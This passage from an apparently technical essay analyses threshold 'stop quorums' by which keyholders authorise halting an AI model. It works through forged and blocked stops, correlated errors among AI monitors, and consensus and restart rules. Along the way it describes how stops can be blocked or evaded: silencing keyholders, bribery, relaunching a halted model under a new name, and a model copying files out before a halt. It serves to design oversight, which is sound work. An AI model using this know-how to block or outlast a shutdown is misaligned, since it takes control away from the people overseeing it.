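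The trade-off still applies when votes are weighted. Suppose members hold W votes in total, in whole numbers, and a stop requires t of them. A forger then needs t votes, and a blocker must remove W − t + 1. The rule therefore tolerates the loss of t − 1 votes to forgery and W − t to refusal, which add up to W − 1. Changing the weights can match the rule more closely to the threats, but it cannot protect a group against both forged and blocked stops if some A and R together contain everyone, because the proof with the two situations does not depend on how the controller adds up the signatures.

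Sometimes no assignment of voting weights prevents both forged and blocked stops, even though another rule does. Zanolini's smallest example has four members, and a stop quorum with four keyholders might face the same problem. Keyholders 1 and 2 buy their key storage from one supplier, and 3 and 4 buy theirs from another. Keyholders 1 and 3 work in one city, and 2 and 4 in another. A break-in at a supplier produces two false signatures, while a power cut in a city silences two keyholders. If a stop needs t votes, preventing forgery requires each supplier's pair to have fewer than t, so all four keyholders have fewer than 2t. Preventing blocking requires each city's pair to have at least t, because it must be able to authorize a stop when the other city loses power, so all four have at least 2t. No weights can meet both requirements, but requiring one signature from each supplier's customers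 prevents both failures.

The same trade-off applies when some signers have more power than others. Shamir describes a company in which the president holds three pieces of a key, each vice-president two and each executive one, and signing a cheque takes three pieces. The president can sign alone, and a vice-president can sign with one executive. If an AI company gave its regulator enough pieces to order a stop alone, the regulator could halt the model without waiting for anyone, but so could anyone who stole those pieces. A veto has the opposite effect. If every stop needs the chief executive's signature, a thief can't forge a stop without the chief executive's key, but the chief executive can block any stop.

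### Timeouts

Timing the keyholders' answers wouldn't help a controller tell the two situations above apart. Suppose it halts a minute after receiving an order unless enough keyholders have objected. In both situations, the same keyholders object at the same times on the controller's clock, so it makes the same decision.

The company could go further and count silence as a vote to stop, so that the controller halts unless at least m of the seven keyholders send "carry on" by the deadline. An attacker could then force an unjustified halt without stealing any keys, by silencing 8 − m keyholders so that fewer than m can answer. Preventing a justified halt would take m false messages. The rule tolerates 7 − m silenced keyholders and m − 1 lying ones, which again add up to six, but silence now causes unwanted halts and false signatures prevent necessary ones. This could be worthwhile if keys are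 harder to steal than networks are to disrupt, or if an unwanted halt does little harm.

### Keyholders who fall silent but do not lie

Zanolini states that the condition on A and R is necessary regardless of network timing. That is correct if the keyholders in R can sign false statements that there is no emergency. If an attacker can only silence them, whether the condition is necessary depends on network timing.

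In the earlier case, both auditors have signed and the other five keyholders have not. If the order is forged, those five are honest and can send "no emergency", but in a real emergency the attacker has silenced them and they send nothing. The company could therefore require every keyholder to answer each stop order with either a signature or "no emergency". On a synchronous network with a known limit on how long keyholders take to reply, the controller waits until any honest answer must have arrived. It then keeps the machines running if it has received a "no emergency" message, and halts them if it has received only signatures for a stop.

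If nobody can fake a "no emergency" message, one honest answer is enough to decide whether to stop the model. With seven keyholders, an attacker could make six sign a false stop order, and the seventh's objection would defeat it. In a real emergency, the attacker could silence six, and the seventh's signature would still halt the model. The group can therefore tolerate six failures of either kind instead of three.

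On an asynchronous network the gain disappears. In the emergency, the five silenced keyholders never answer, and the controller must halt eventually. Suppose it halts at 12:10, having received only the auditors' signatures. In the forgery, the five honest keyholders send "no emergency" at noon, but the network delivers their messages at 12:11. Up to 12:10 the controller receives exactly what it received in the emergency, so it halts a harmless model. Waiting longer would not help, because the network could delay the messages even longer. Malkhi and Reiter designed their quorums around the same limitation, which is that nobody can accurately detect which servers have failed when delays have no bound. The argument also applies to partially synchronous networks, because the unknown bound on delays may exceed the controller's wait, or the bound may not take effect until after 12:10.

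Even on a synchronous network, the advantage depends on what the attacker can do. If an intruder signs as the auditors and cuts off the other five keyholders in the same attack, the controller receives the auditors' signatures and nothing from the others, just as in the emergency. The original limit also returns if a thief can use a stolen key to sign both "no emergency" and "stop", or if a keyholder is bribed, since a bribed keyholder can sign either message. Storing separate keys for the two messages in different places would reduce the risk from theft but not from bribery. The reply limit must also give people time to respond. If the controller has to give a sleeping regulator two hours to wake up and object, every genuine stop takes at least two hours unless all seven keyholders sign sooner.

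## Failure probabilities and keyholders that fail together

A four-of-seven rule tolerates three stolen keys and three missing keyholders, but keyholders are unreachable far more often than their keys are stolen. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining each key in any year, and that each keyholder has a 5% chance of being unreachable when someone orders a stop. These figures are illustrative. Assume for now that all these events are independent, so that one theft or absence makes no other more likely.

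### Seven keyholders who fail independently

An attacker who has k or more keys can forge a stop. The probability of this is

F(k) = Σ C(7, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99⁷⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 7,

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j keyholders out of seven. A genuine stop fails if fewer than k keyholders can sign, which means that at least 8 − k are unreachable:

B(k) = Σ C(7, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁷⁻ʲ, summed from j = 8 − k to 7.

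| Signatures required (k) | Forged stop, per year | Blocked stop, per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 × 10⁻² | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹² | 4.4 × 10⁻² |
| 7 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹ |

Raising the threshold from three signatures to four makes a forged stop about 99 times less likely, but makes a genuine stop about 32 times more likely to be blocked. If all seven keyholders must sign, nearly a third of genuine stops fail.

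The forging column assumes that one attacker obtains all the stolen keys. The blocking column assumes that the thief only copies a key, so its owner can still sign. If every compromised keyholder also refused to sign, the chance of losing each signature would be 5.95% instead of 5%, and a four-of-seven stop would fail about twice as often, with probability 3.8 × 10⁻⁴.

If keyholders fail independently, adding more of them can reduce both risks at once. Under a four-of-nine rule, each kind of failure has a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is lower than under a three-of-seven rule.

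### How costs determine the best threshold

Let c_F be the cost of a forged stop, c_B the cost of a blocked one, and m the expected number of emergencies per year. The expected yearly loss is

L(k) = c_F × F(k) + m × c_B × B(k).

Requiring one more signature prevents a forgery only when the attacker has exactly k keys, and it blocks a genuine stop only when exactly k keyholders are reachable. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 therefore pays if

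m × c_B / c_F < P(exactly k keys stolen) / P(exactly k keyholders reachable) = 19.8⁷⁻ᵏ / 95ᵏ.

Here 19.8 is 0.99/0.05 and 95 is 0.95/0.01. The right-hand side is about 337 for k = 2, 0.18 for k = 3 and 0.000095 for k = 4. With one emergency a year, three signatures are best unless a blocked stop does more than 337 times as much harm as a forged one, or a forged stop does more than 5.6 times as much harm as a blocked one. Four are best if a forged stop does between 5.6 and about 10,500 times as much harm as a blocked one.

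If a blocked stop and a forged stop are equally bad, the best threshold is three, although four tolerates equal numbers of thefts and absences. If emergencies come only once a decade, three is better than four only if a blocked stop is at least 1.8 times as bad as a forged one. Each threshold is best over a wide range of relative severity, so the company can usually choose well from a rough estimate.

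*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies the same comparison to committees that accept or reject proposals. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including code review and fact checking, then estimated error rates on half the items and tested thresholds on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by how much loss each kind of error causes, while treating errors as independent, reduced the average to 52.50, which was most of the improvement. Allowing for correlated errors as well reduced it to 50.77.

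Keyholders also differ, so the best rule may not be a plain count. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, study a similar problem, in which a system must recognise its owner from a set of credentials. Each credential has some probability of being held by only the owner, only an attacker, both or neither. They proved that on an asynchronous network no useful rule is better than a different one in every case, so the choice must depend on the probabilities. In their calculations for cryptocurrency wallets, adding a few easily lost passwords to well-kept keys reduced the chance of failure by orders of magnitude. A keyholder who is often unreachable can likewise be worth adding, if the rule doesn't depend too heavily on them.

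### Five servers instead of four

Failure probabilities can also distinguish designs that tolerate the same number of faults. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) examined Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a protocol that lets servers agree on the order of requests even if some are Byzantine. They gave each server a fixed probability of failing. For every combination of failed and working servers, they checked whether the working servers could ever settle on different results, which would violate safety, and whether they would eventually process every request, which is liveness. They then added up the probabilities of the good combinations to get the system's reliability. The calculation assumes that servers fail independently and that failed servers are not replaced.

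With a 1% chance of failure per server, the two smallest systems compare as follows:

| Servers | Quorum size | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 4 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |

Going from quorums of three out of four servers to quorums of four out of five reduces the chance of a safety failure 60-fold, from 0.06% to 0.0010%, while the chance of a liveness failure rises only from 0.06% to 0.10%. The usual count of guaranteed fault tolerance doesn't reflect this benefit, because it is one fault for both systems. Safety improves because the quorums overlap more. Any two quorums share at least two members in the four-server system, so two Byzantine servers can be enough to make the results conflict, but with five servers they share at least three, so it takes three. Either system stalls if two servers fail, which is slightly more likely with five servers than with four.

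Stop quorums show an effect similar to PBFT's, although a safety failure in PBFT is a pair of conflicting results rather than a forged stop. If each keyholder independently has a 1% chance of having their key stolen and a 1% chance of being absent, requiring four of five keyholders instead of three of four makes forged stops about 80 times less likely and blocked stops about two-thirds more likely.

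Frank and colleagues warn that real faults are not independent and that they cluster around software updates, such as the faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike, and around newly discovered flaws in hardware that many machines share. They describe modelling correlated failures as an open challenge.

### One event that affects several keyholders

Suppose there is a 1% chance during any emergency that a single event silences all seven keyholders. It could be an outage of the messaging service that carries their stop orders. A genuine stop then fails with probability

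0.01 + 0.99 × B(k),

which is at least 1% whatever the threshold. For a three-of-seven rule, the probability rises from 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ to just over 1%, an increase of about 1,700 times. Letting a single signature stop the model wouldn't remove the 1%, and neither would adding keyholders who use the same messaging service.

Unwanted halts have the same floor. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker sends a false but convincing alert to all seven keyholders, and that they all sign. This stop would be mistaken rather than forged, but the hospital would still lose the model. The yearly probability of an unwanted halt is 0.01 + 0.99 × F(k). Under a four-of-seven rule, the possibility of this attack raises that probability from 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1%, and requiring all seven signatures wouldn't bring it below 1%.

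These floors hardly affect the choice of threshold, because they add almost the same amount to the risk at every k. They matter more for deciding where to put effort, since reducing the chance of the messaging outage from 1% to 0.9% would prevent about five times as many blocked stops as lowering the threshold from four to one.

Shared causes are easy to miss. With the messaging outage included, the correlation between two keyholders' absences is only 0.16, which might look harmless. Drills can easily fail to reveal them too. If the company held a drill every week for a year, and each had a 1% chance of coinciding with such an outage, there would be a 59% chance that none did.

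An event that affects only some keyholders is different, because the threshold can then matter a great deal. In the earlier example, the three officers kept their keys in one vault, and a power cut could silence the two auditors and the regulator. Give the vault theft a probability of 1% per year and the power cut 1% per emergency, on top of the independent failures:

| Signatures required (k) | Unwanted halt, alert fools all seven | Blocked stop, outage silences all seven | Forged stop, thief takes three keys | Blocked stop, power cut silences three |
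|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.015% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 1.02% | 0.039% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 1.37% | 0.0006% | 1.37% |

With a threshold of three signatures, a compromise of the vault alone can forge a stop, and with a threshold of five, the power cut alone can block one. With four, either event causes a failure only if an independent failure also occurs. If forged and blocked stops are equally harmful and there is one emergency a year, the best threshold is therefore four instead of three. The company can reduce the probability of failure below that of a shared event only if every shared cause of false signatures affects fewer than k keyholders and every shared cause of silence affects at most n − k.

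### The honest quorum problem

The deceptive alert succeeds without any keyholder breaking a rule. He and Yu (2026) study this kind of failure in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, which looks at groups of AI agents that approve changes to computer systems. In their central case, an agent has a genuine identity, answers on time, and signs only one verdict on each proposal, but the verdict is wrong. They call this an epistemic fault. The honest quorum problem arises when enough agents with this fault endorse the same bad proposal to produce a valid certificate. The word "honest" means only that the members follow the protocol.

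A decision rule based only on identities, signatures and verdicts provably cannot guarantee correct decisions if honest members can make errors in any pattern, because the same signed verdicts could accompany a good proposal or a bad one. A guarantee also requires, for example, an independent check of the proposal or a justified limit on how many honest members will be wrong at the same time.

With such limits, the threshold can be calculated. Let f be the number of Byzantine members. Let e be the most honest members who will wrongly endorse the same bad proposal, and u the most who will fail to endorse a good one, each at a stated level of confidence. A bad proposal cannot pass if k > f + e, and a good one can pass if k ≤ n − f − u. Both are possible only if

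n > 2f + e + u.

This condition has the same form as the earlier n > a + r + 2b, but the letters stand for different things. Members who are fooled into signing falsely count like stolen keys, and members who wrongly hesitate count like sleeping keyholders. But e and u are now statistical estimates, so the protection holds only as often as those estimates are right.

He and Yu illustrate the calculation with invented figures for seven AI agents, one of them Byzantine. For seven copies of one model, they suppose that up to five honest agents endorse the same bad proposal and up to two fail to endorse a good one. The threshold would have to be seven to prevent bad approvals and at most four to allow good ones, so no threshold works. For agents from three model families, they lower these limits to two and one. Thresholds of four and five then meet both conditions, but He and Yu also require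 that two conflicting certificates can never form, and only five meets that requirement.

They also proved a general version of the floor. If a hidden cause makes a group large enough to meet the threshold endorse a bad proposal, the risk of a bad approval is at least the probability of that cause. Adding more copies of the same model doesn't lower that floor.

Estimating e and u is difficult. The estimates apply only to the kind of cases used to measure them, and an attacker who knows where the agents are weak can choose other cases. He and Yu add that a few hundred test cases cannot show that bad approvals happen less than once in a million. Real emergencies involving AI systems are rare, and drills may not resemble them, so a company would have little data on its own keyholders.

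### How often AI models err together

A company might want to replace some of its human keyholders with AI monitors because the monitors are available at all hours. Existing measurements suggest that several monitors would provide much less protection than the same number of independent judges.

In the votes that Li and Hai collected, asking the same model repeatedly added almost nothing, because the median correlation between errors was 1.00. Between openly available models from different families, the correlation still averaged about 0.6. These correlations are between the models' underlying scores, which the researchers inferred from yes-or-no votes. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, their formula implies that a majority vote of infinitely many models would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

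Models' errors are also correlated on other tasks. When models answered questions on Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The errors of human keyholders who all read the same alert could be more correlated than that.

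Buying monitors from different suppliers may not reduce shared errors much. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear sign that models from one family shared more errors on bad proposals than models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no distinguishable difference among 15 small models estimating quantities. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on errors between models with shared characteristics, but it also found that two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so better monitors would not necessarily be more independent.

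None of these tasks involved deciding whether to stop an AI system, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they make independence a poor default assumption. A company could test proposed monitors on the same set of staged emergencies and false alarms, and count how many fail together rather than how often each one fails.

Shared errors can also make unanimity suspicious. Suppose the deceptive alert always fools all seven keyholders. Six signatures would then be stronger evidence of a real emergency than seven, because the deceptive alert would have produced all seven. Li and Hai show that this can happen in their model when errors are more strongly correlated for bad proposals than for good ones. A k-of-n rule cannot account for this effect, because an extra signature never counts against a stop.

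### Five validators and a veto

A simple formula for shared errors appears in the work of Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, who designed a language for setting out how people and AI agents develop software together. Validators check each piece of work before it can proceed. Suppose each misses a defect with probability p, and a fraction ρ of the checks depend on a blind spot that all the validators share. All K validators then miss the defect with probability

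ρp + (1 − ρ)pᴷ.

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, three validators miss 6.6% of defects and five miss 6.0%. Adding more validators cannot reduce the miss rate below ρp, which is 6%.

Prifti and colleagues also simulated five validators, of which zero to five were compromised and the honest ones were 70% accurate. They ran each combination 20,000 times under four policies, which required approval from any one validator, a majority, a two-thirds quorum, or all five. In one set of runs the compromised validators approved everything, and in the other they blocked everything.

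The strictest policy, which required all five validators to approve, held up best against compromised validators that always approved. Under it, bad work passed in 2.2% of runs with three compromised validators and 14.8% with four. Under the majority policy, bad work passed in 2.2% of runs with only two compromised validators. But a single validator that always blocked stopped all good work under every policy.

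This result covers only policies that include a veto. A validator in the simulated system can issue a "blocker", which halts the work before the policy counts any approvals. All four policies therefore amount to a one-of-five rule for stopping work, and one false signature is always enough to stop it. A three-of-five stop rule without a veto would withstand two compromised members of either kind, but the simulation didn't test one. The simulated attackers were also simple programs that gave the same verdict every time.

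Prifti and colleagues defend the veto on the grounds that a false block does less harm than a missed defect. A false block is visible, and a person can identify the validator responsible from the log and review the decision, whereas a defect that gets through may go unnoticed. The veto is a reasonable choice when a false block delays a software change, but it is harder to justify if a hospital loses its model while someone reviews the log.

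## Stopping alone compared with stopping and restarting

A threshold determines only when the keyholders have authorized a stop. The controllers at A, B and C can then halt without first agreeing with one another, if "stopped" is final and no other order competes with it. Each controller halts when it has a valid stop certificate, and passes the certificate on. The controllers don't need what computer scientists call consensus, in which all working participants must settle on one common value when several are possible. Consensus takes extra rounds of messages and can stall when participants fail.

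### Halting and forwarding

Suppose the network is asynchronous but reliable, so every message eventually arrives if its sender and recipient are working. Kleppmann and Howard (2020), in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, make the same assumption, and point out that senders can achieve it by retransmitting lost messages. With a four-of-seven rule, the protocol is:

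1. A keyholder who wants a stop signs the order and sends the signature to all three controllers.
2. Each controller checks and stores the signatures it receives.
3. When a controller has valid signatures on one order from four different keyholders, it saves them to disk as a certificate and halts its machines. It does the same if another controller sends it a complete certificate.
4. It sends the certificate to the other controllers, and repeats this until they acknowledge it.
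5. It never restarts its machines.

As in the earlier case, a bribed keyholder, here an officer, sends the fourth signature only to controller A. A halts at noon. Its certificate reaches B at 12:05 but doesn't reach C until 14:00 because of congestion. B and C each check the four signatures themselves and halt. The controllers don't vote, and none waits for another's reply before halting.

The protocol never halts a centre without a certificate, because only step 3 halts machines. If four honest keyholders sign, their signatures eventually reach every working controller, so every working controller halts. If one working controller halts, the others eventually do too, because it keeps forwarding the certificate. This holds even if the controller crashes, provided it recovers and resumes forwarding from its disk. If a fire destroyed A's controller just after it halted, B and C might never get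 the bribed officer's signature, but if four honest keyholders signed, their signatures would still reach B and C directly.

Under the protocol, corrupt controllers cannot make an honest one halt without a certificate, however many of them there are. But they can keep a certificate from reaching C if all of C's connections run through them. Kleppmann and Howard assume that the honest participants form a connected network, because no algorithm can guarantee communication between two participants who can reach each other only through faulty ones. Each keyholder should therefore be able to reach each controller without going through the other data centres.

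Several keyholders may also notice the danger at once and start separate orders. If three sign order 17 and the other four divide between orders 18 and 19, no order has four signatures. Stanford lecture slides on Byzantine agreement show how a split vote like this can leave a consensus system stuck, because its members cannot change their votes. Stop orders avoid the problem because they all have the same effect, so an honest keyholder can sign every one.

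### What reliable broadcast adds

Forwarding certificates is a simple form of reliable broadcast, a method of spreading messages that dates from the mid-1980s. Its main guarantee, as Kleppmann and Howard define it, is that if one correct participant delivers a message, all correct participants eventually deliver it. To deliver a message means to act on it, which for a controller means halting. Reliable broadcast does not fix the order in which messages arrive, unlike total order broadcast, a stronger method that requires consensus.

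The best-known version of reliable broadcast for Byzantine participants is Gabriel Bracha's, which dates from 1987, according to *Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast With a Message Adversary* (2022). Recipients echo what they have received to one another. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) explains that a faulty sender can then only send nothing or get the same message to every correct participant. Bracha's algorithm uses no signatures and works only if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine. *Simple and Efficient Reliable Broadcast in the Presence of Byzantine Processes* (2015) states the same limit for its own algorithm. Three controllers using either algorithm therefore could not tolerate one corrupt member.

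This limit doesn't apply to stop certificates, partly because anyone can check their signatures and partly because the controllers don't need identical certificates. For example, controller A can halt on signatures from the three officers and the regulator, while controller B halts on signatures from the auditors, the regulator and the device.

Even with signatures, ruling out two different messages from the same sender takes an extra round. *Interactive Consistency in practical, mostly-asynchronous systems* (2014) describes a protocol in which a sender first sends its value to all n participants. Each participant signs an endorsement of the first value it receives from that sender and ignores any other. The sender collects n − t endorsements, where t is the number of faults the system must tolerate, and sends them out with the value as proof that it is the only one. This extra round is worthwhile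 if two values could conflict, but the controllers can skip it because two stop certificates cannot conflict.

### The CALM theorem

The controllers can safely act on incomplete information because nothing they have yet to receive could make a halt wrong. The CALM theorem, short for Consistency As Logical Monotonicity, makes this idea general. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program P monotonic if, for all sets of input S and T,

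S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T).

A program is monotonic if further input can add conclusions but never remove one. The CALM theorem states that a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means messages that the machines would have to exchange even if one of them already held all the data. *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) gave an early proof for database queries.

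Hellerstein and Alvaro compare detecting deadlocks with deleting unused data. Database transactions are deadlocked if they wait for one another in a circle. A machine that finds such a circle can report it immediately, because information from other machines cannot change that finding. But a machine can delete an object only if no reference to it exists anywhere, so it has to hear from every other machine first.

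Once at least four keyholders have signed, no later message can make that untrue, just as with the deadlock. But a finding that fewer than four have signed could be wrong because the fourth signature may be on its way, which is the same problem as with the unused data.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) describes an election with the same structure. Three voters each cast one permanent ballot for a or b. An official can announce a winner as soon as two ballots agree, and can safely announce "no winner yet" before then. But declaring a final result of "no winner" after one ballot for each candidate has arrived excludes the third ballot. Hellerstein calls this kind of irrevocable exclusion a commitment, and argues that the purpose of coordination is to enforce commitments.

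A company could introduce such a commitment by accident if it let stop orders lapse after ten minutes. Suppose the fourth signature reaches A after nine minutes and B after eleven. A halts, but B has already discarded the order. If B also rejects A's certificate as too old, the two centres will differ permanently. Controllers should therefore prevent reuse of certificates by checking serial numbers, not by rejecting old ones.

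Monotonicity guarantees that the centres can always reach a common state, but not that they will. If a cut cable isolates C, C's machines keep running until someone repairs the cable. C then receives the certificate and halts, and the controllers have no conflict to resolve.

### When the controllers need consensus after all

If the keyholders can also order a restart, and each controller obeys whichever order arrived last, two controllers can hold the same certificates and remain in different states. Controller A receives the stop and then the restart, so it runs. Controller B receives the restart and then the stop, so it halts.

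The company can solve part of this problem without consensus. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a shopping-cart design in which a checkout message lists the updates it covers, and each server waits until it has them all. A restart could similarly list the stops it cancels, and a controller would keep its machines halted while it held any stop certificate that no restart listed. Controllers with the same certificates would reach the same state, whatever order they received them in.

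Suppose the keyholders cancel stop 12 and issue stop 13 a minute later. If the restart reaches C before stop 13 does, C runs its machines for a while, although A may already have halted again, because C could not rule out another stop. Listing the cancelled stops is enough if the company can accept such delays, but the controllers need consensus if every centre has to go through the same sequence of stops and restarts.

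An action that must be wholly finished or wholly cancelled also requires consensus. Suppose the model is moving a hospital's records from A to B when a stop order arrives. If A deletes its copy to finish the move while B discards its copy to cancel it, the records are lost. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) studies this problem for databases, where all sites must commit a transaction or all must abort it. A site may commit only after every site has declared itself prepared. In the classic solution, called two-phase commit, a coordinator collects these declarations and announces the result. If the coordinator fails after all the sites have declared themselves prepared, they cannot tell what it decided and have to wait until someone repairs it. Gray and Lamport instead use consensus among 2F + 1 coordinators, which can make progress as long as F + 1 of them are working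 and messages arrive in good time. The FLP theorem makes the condition on message timing unavoidable.

They mention that sites could also stay consistent by always aborting, but dismiss this as trivial. It may be a good solution for a stop order. If A always keeps its copy of the records for a day after a move, both centres can cancel the move without consulting each other. The halt itself should not be all-or-nothing, because any site could then abort it before declaring itself prepared, and one corrupt controller could keep all three centres running.

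Changing the list of keyholders can require consensus too. Suppose the company must always have at least six keyholders. One group of keyholders approves the removal of an auditor, and another approves the removal of an officer. Either removal alone would leave six keyholders, but both together would leave five. If A accepts one removal while B accepts the other, they break the rule when they exchange updates. Kleppmann and Howard proved that a replicated database can preserve its rules despite any number of Byzantine participants if and only if updates that are valid separately remain valid when merged. They give the example of two payments that a customer can afford separately but not together.

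Some membership changes can be made without consensus. *Dynamic Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (2020) shows how participants can join and leave on an asynchronous network, and *Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures* (2020) shows how a system can replace its servers without consensus on which set is current. The company could also let one party, such as the regulator, make all changes to the list. As Hellerstein points out, a choice with a single owner needs no coordination. However, anyone who stole the regulator's key could then appoint four keyholders and forge a stop.

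### Allow lists and deny lists

A stop order withdraws a permission, which can be harder than granting one. *The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects* (Frey, Gestin and Raynal, 2023) compares two ways to control access to a resource: an allow list, which gives access only to users a manager has listed, and a deny list, which gives access to everyone except those a manager has listed. In both cases, users run a check to show that they have permission, and anyone can read a record of the checks that passed.

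Frey and colleagues measure how hard each list is to build by its consensus number, the largest number of processes that can reach consensus using the list and ordinary shared memory, without waiting for any process that might have crashed. An allow list has consensus number 1, so engineers can build it without consensus. A deny list's consensus number equals the number of processes that can run checks.

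The difference comes from what each list must guarantee about delays. A new permission that takes effect late, or works only intermittently at first, inconveniences the user but isn't dangerous. A revoked permission that works again could let an attacker in. Frey and colleagues therefore require that once a check has failed because of a revocation, every later check on the same item also fails, which they call the anti-flickering property.

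The proof shows how three controllers could use a deny list to choose one of three proposals:

1. Each controller writes its proposal in shared memory.
2. It runs a check on an item that everyone may initially use.
3. It revokes the item, and repeats the check until it fails.
4. It reads the record of checks that passed.
5. It adopts the proposal of the lowest-numbered controller in that record.

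By the time any controller reads the record, a check has failed, so no further check can pass and the record cannot change. The record is not empty, because the first controller to revoke the item had already passed a check. All three controllers therefore read the same names and choose the same proposal. The method does not work with an allow list, because the record could still grow after a controller had read it.

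Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable Shared Objects*, study a stricter deny list, on which every check fails as soon as a revocation is complete. If n processes can both revoke and check, its consensus number is n, as for the anti-flickering version. In their construction, a process revokes permission by writing "false" in shared memory, and checks permission by reading what the others have written. Ordinary shared memory would be enough for immediate revocation if the list didn't also have to keep a record of exactly who passed a check before the revocation.

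Data centres do not share a memory, so they would have to simulate one by exchanging messages. C's controller would have to check with other centres before each batch of work, in case they had received a stop. If a partition isolated C, the controller would have to pause work or risk continuing after a stop. Hellerstein derives the general limit, which Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch first proved. During a partition, a system that stores even a single value cannot both answer every request and keep that value consistent.

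Under these results, the stop quorum needs no consensus if the company requires only an eventual halt. If the company requires an immediate halt, each centre must check with other centres before every batch. If investigators also need an agreed list of the batches that ran before the stop, the three controllers need consensus, but the seven keyholders don't. Frey and colleagues make a similar point about Sovrin, a digital identity system. It records revocations on a ledger shared by all its participants, although agreement between the user and the party checking the credential would be enough. Their proofs assume shared memory and crash faults, so they indicate who must coordinate on a real network, but not how many corrupt controllers it can tolerate.

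Some systems avoid coordination by undoing changes made after a revocation. *GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shared travel plan. Eve's tablet is stolen, and Alice revokes Eve's access. Meanwhile, the tablet makes a change, which some copies of the plan accept because the revocation has not reached them. When the revocation arrives, they reverse the change. This works for a travel plan, but if a model copies files to an outside server before the stop arrives, the controllers cannot take the files back.

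### Thresholds for stopping and restarting

The keyholders need a rule that prevents a premature restart, regardless of how the controllers handle message order. Consensus protocols prevent conflicting decisions by requiring any two quorums to share a member, a property called quorum intersection. If some members may be Byzantine, any two quorums must share at least one honest member, because a Byzantine member could support both decisions.

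Let k_s be the number of signatures required for a stop and k_r the number required for a restart. The two certificates together carry k_s + k_r signatures, but there are only n keyholders, so at least k_s + k_r − n of them must have signed both. Up to f of these may be Byzantine. To ensure that at least one honest keyholder signed both, the company needs

k_s + k_r ≥ n + f + 1.

With seven keyholders, of whom two may be Byzantine, the stop and restart thresholds must add up to at least ten. Suppose the company required three signatures for a stop and five for a restart, a total of only eight. An honest auditor and two bribed officers could sign a stop. The same two officers could then sign a restart with three honest keyholders who had not signed the stop. The model would run again without the consent of the one honest person who ordered the halt.

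If the company only needed to prevent forged stops, k_s = 3 would be enough, because two Byzantine keyholders cannot produce three signatures. But if a restart must also remain possible when two keyholders refuse, k_r can be at most five, so k_s must rise to five. A stop can then tolerate only two missing keyholders instead of four.

In general, a restart survives f refusals if k_r ≤ n − f, and a stop survives them if k_s ≤ n − f. Combining these limits with the intersection condition gives

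2(n − f) ≥ n + f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1.

Seven is the minimum number of keyholders for f = 2. The Stanford slides derive the same number for a consensus system with N members and a single quorum size T. Such a system remains safe with up to 2T − N − 1 Byzantine members and can make progress with up to N − T failed ones. With seven members and quorums of five, both limits are two. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* credits Bracha and Sam Toueg with proving the one-third bound for Byzantine consensus.

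If a company can accept a restart that requires all seven signatures, it can keep k_s at three. The table gives the lowest restart threshold for each stop threshold from three to seven.

| Signatures to stop (k_s) | Signatures to restart (k_r) | Missing keyholders a stop tolerates | Missing keyholders a restart tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
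| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The last two columns always add up to n − f − 1, which is four here, so making a stop easier to complete makes a restart easier to block. With thresholds of three to stop and seven to restart, a single lost key would keep the model off permanently, just as one lost key voided the cryptographers' election. Thresholds of four and six avoid this and still allow a stop with three keyholders missing.

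A high restart threshold offers little protection if there is an easier way to get the model running. If five keyholders can change the list, they can remove the two who refuse to sign a restart, and a seven-signature rule gives no more protection than a five-signature one. Changing the list while the model is halted should therefore take at least as many signatures as restarting it. The company could also launch a copy of the halted model under a new name, so a stop is final only if the rule also covers copies.

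### Whether honest signers would refuse a premature restart

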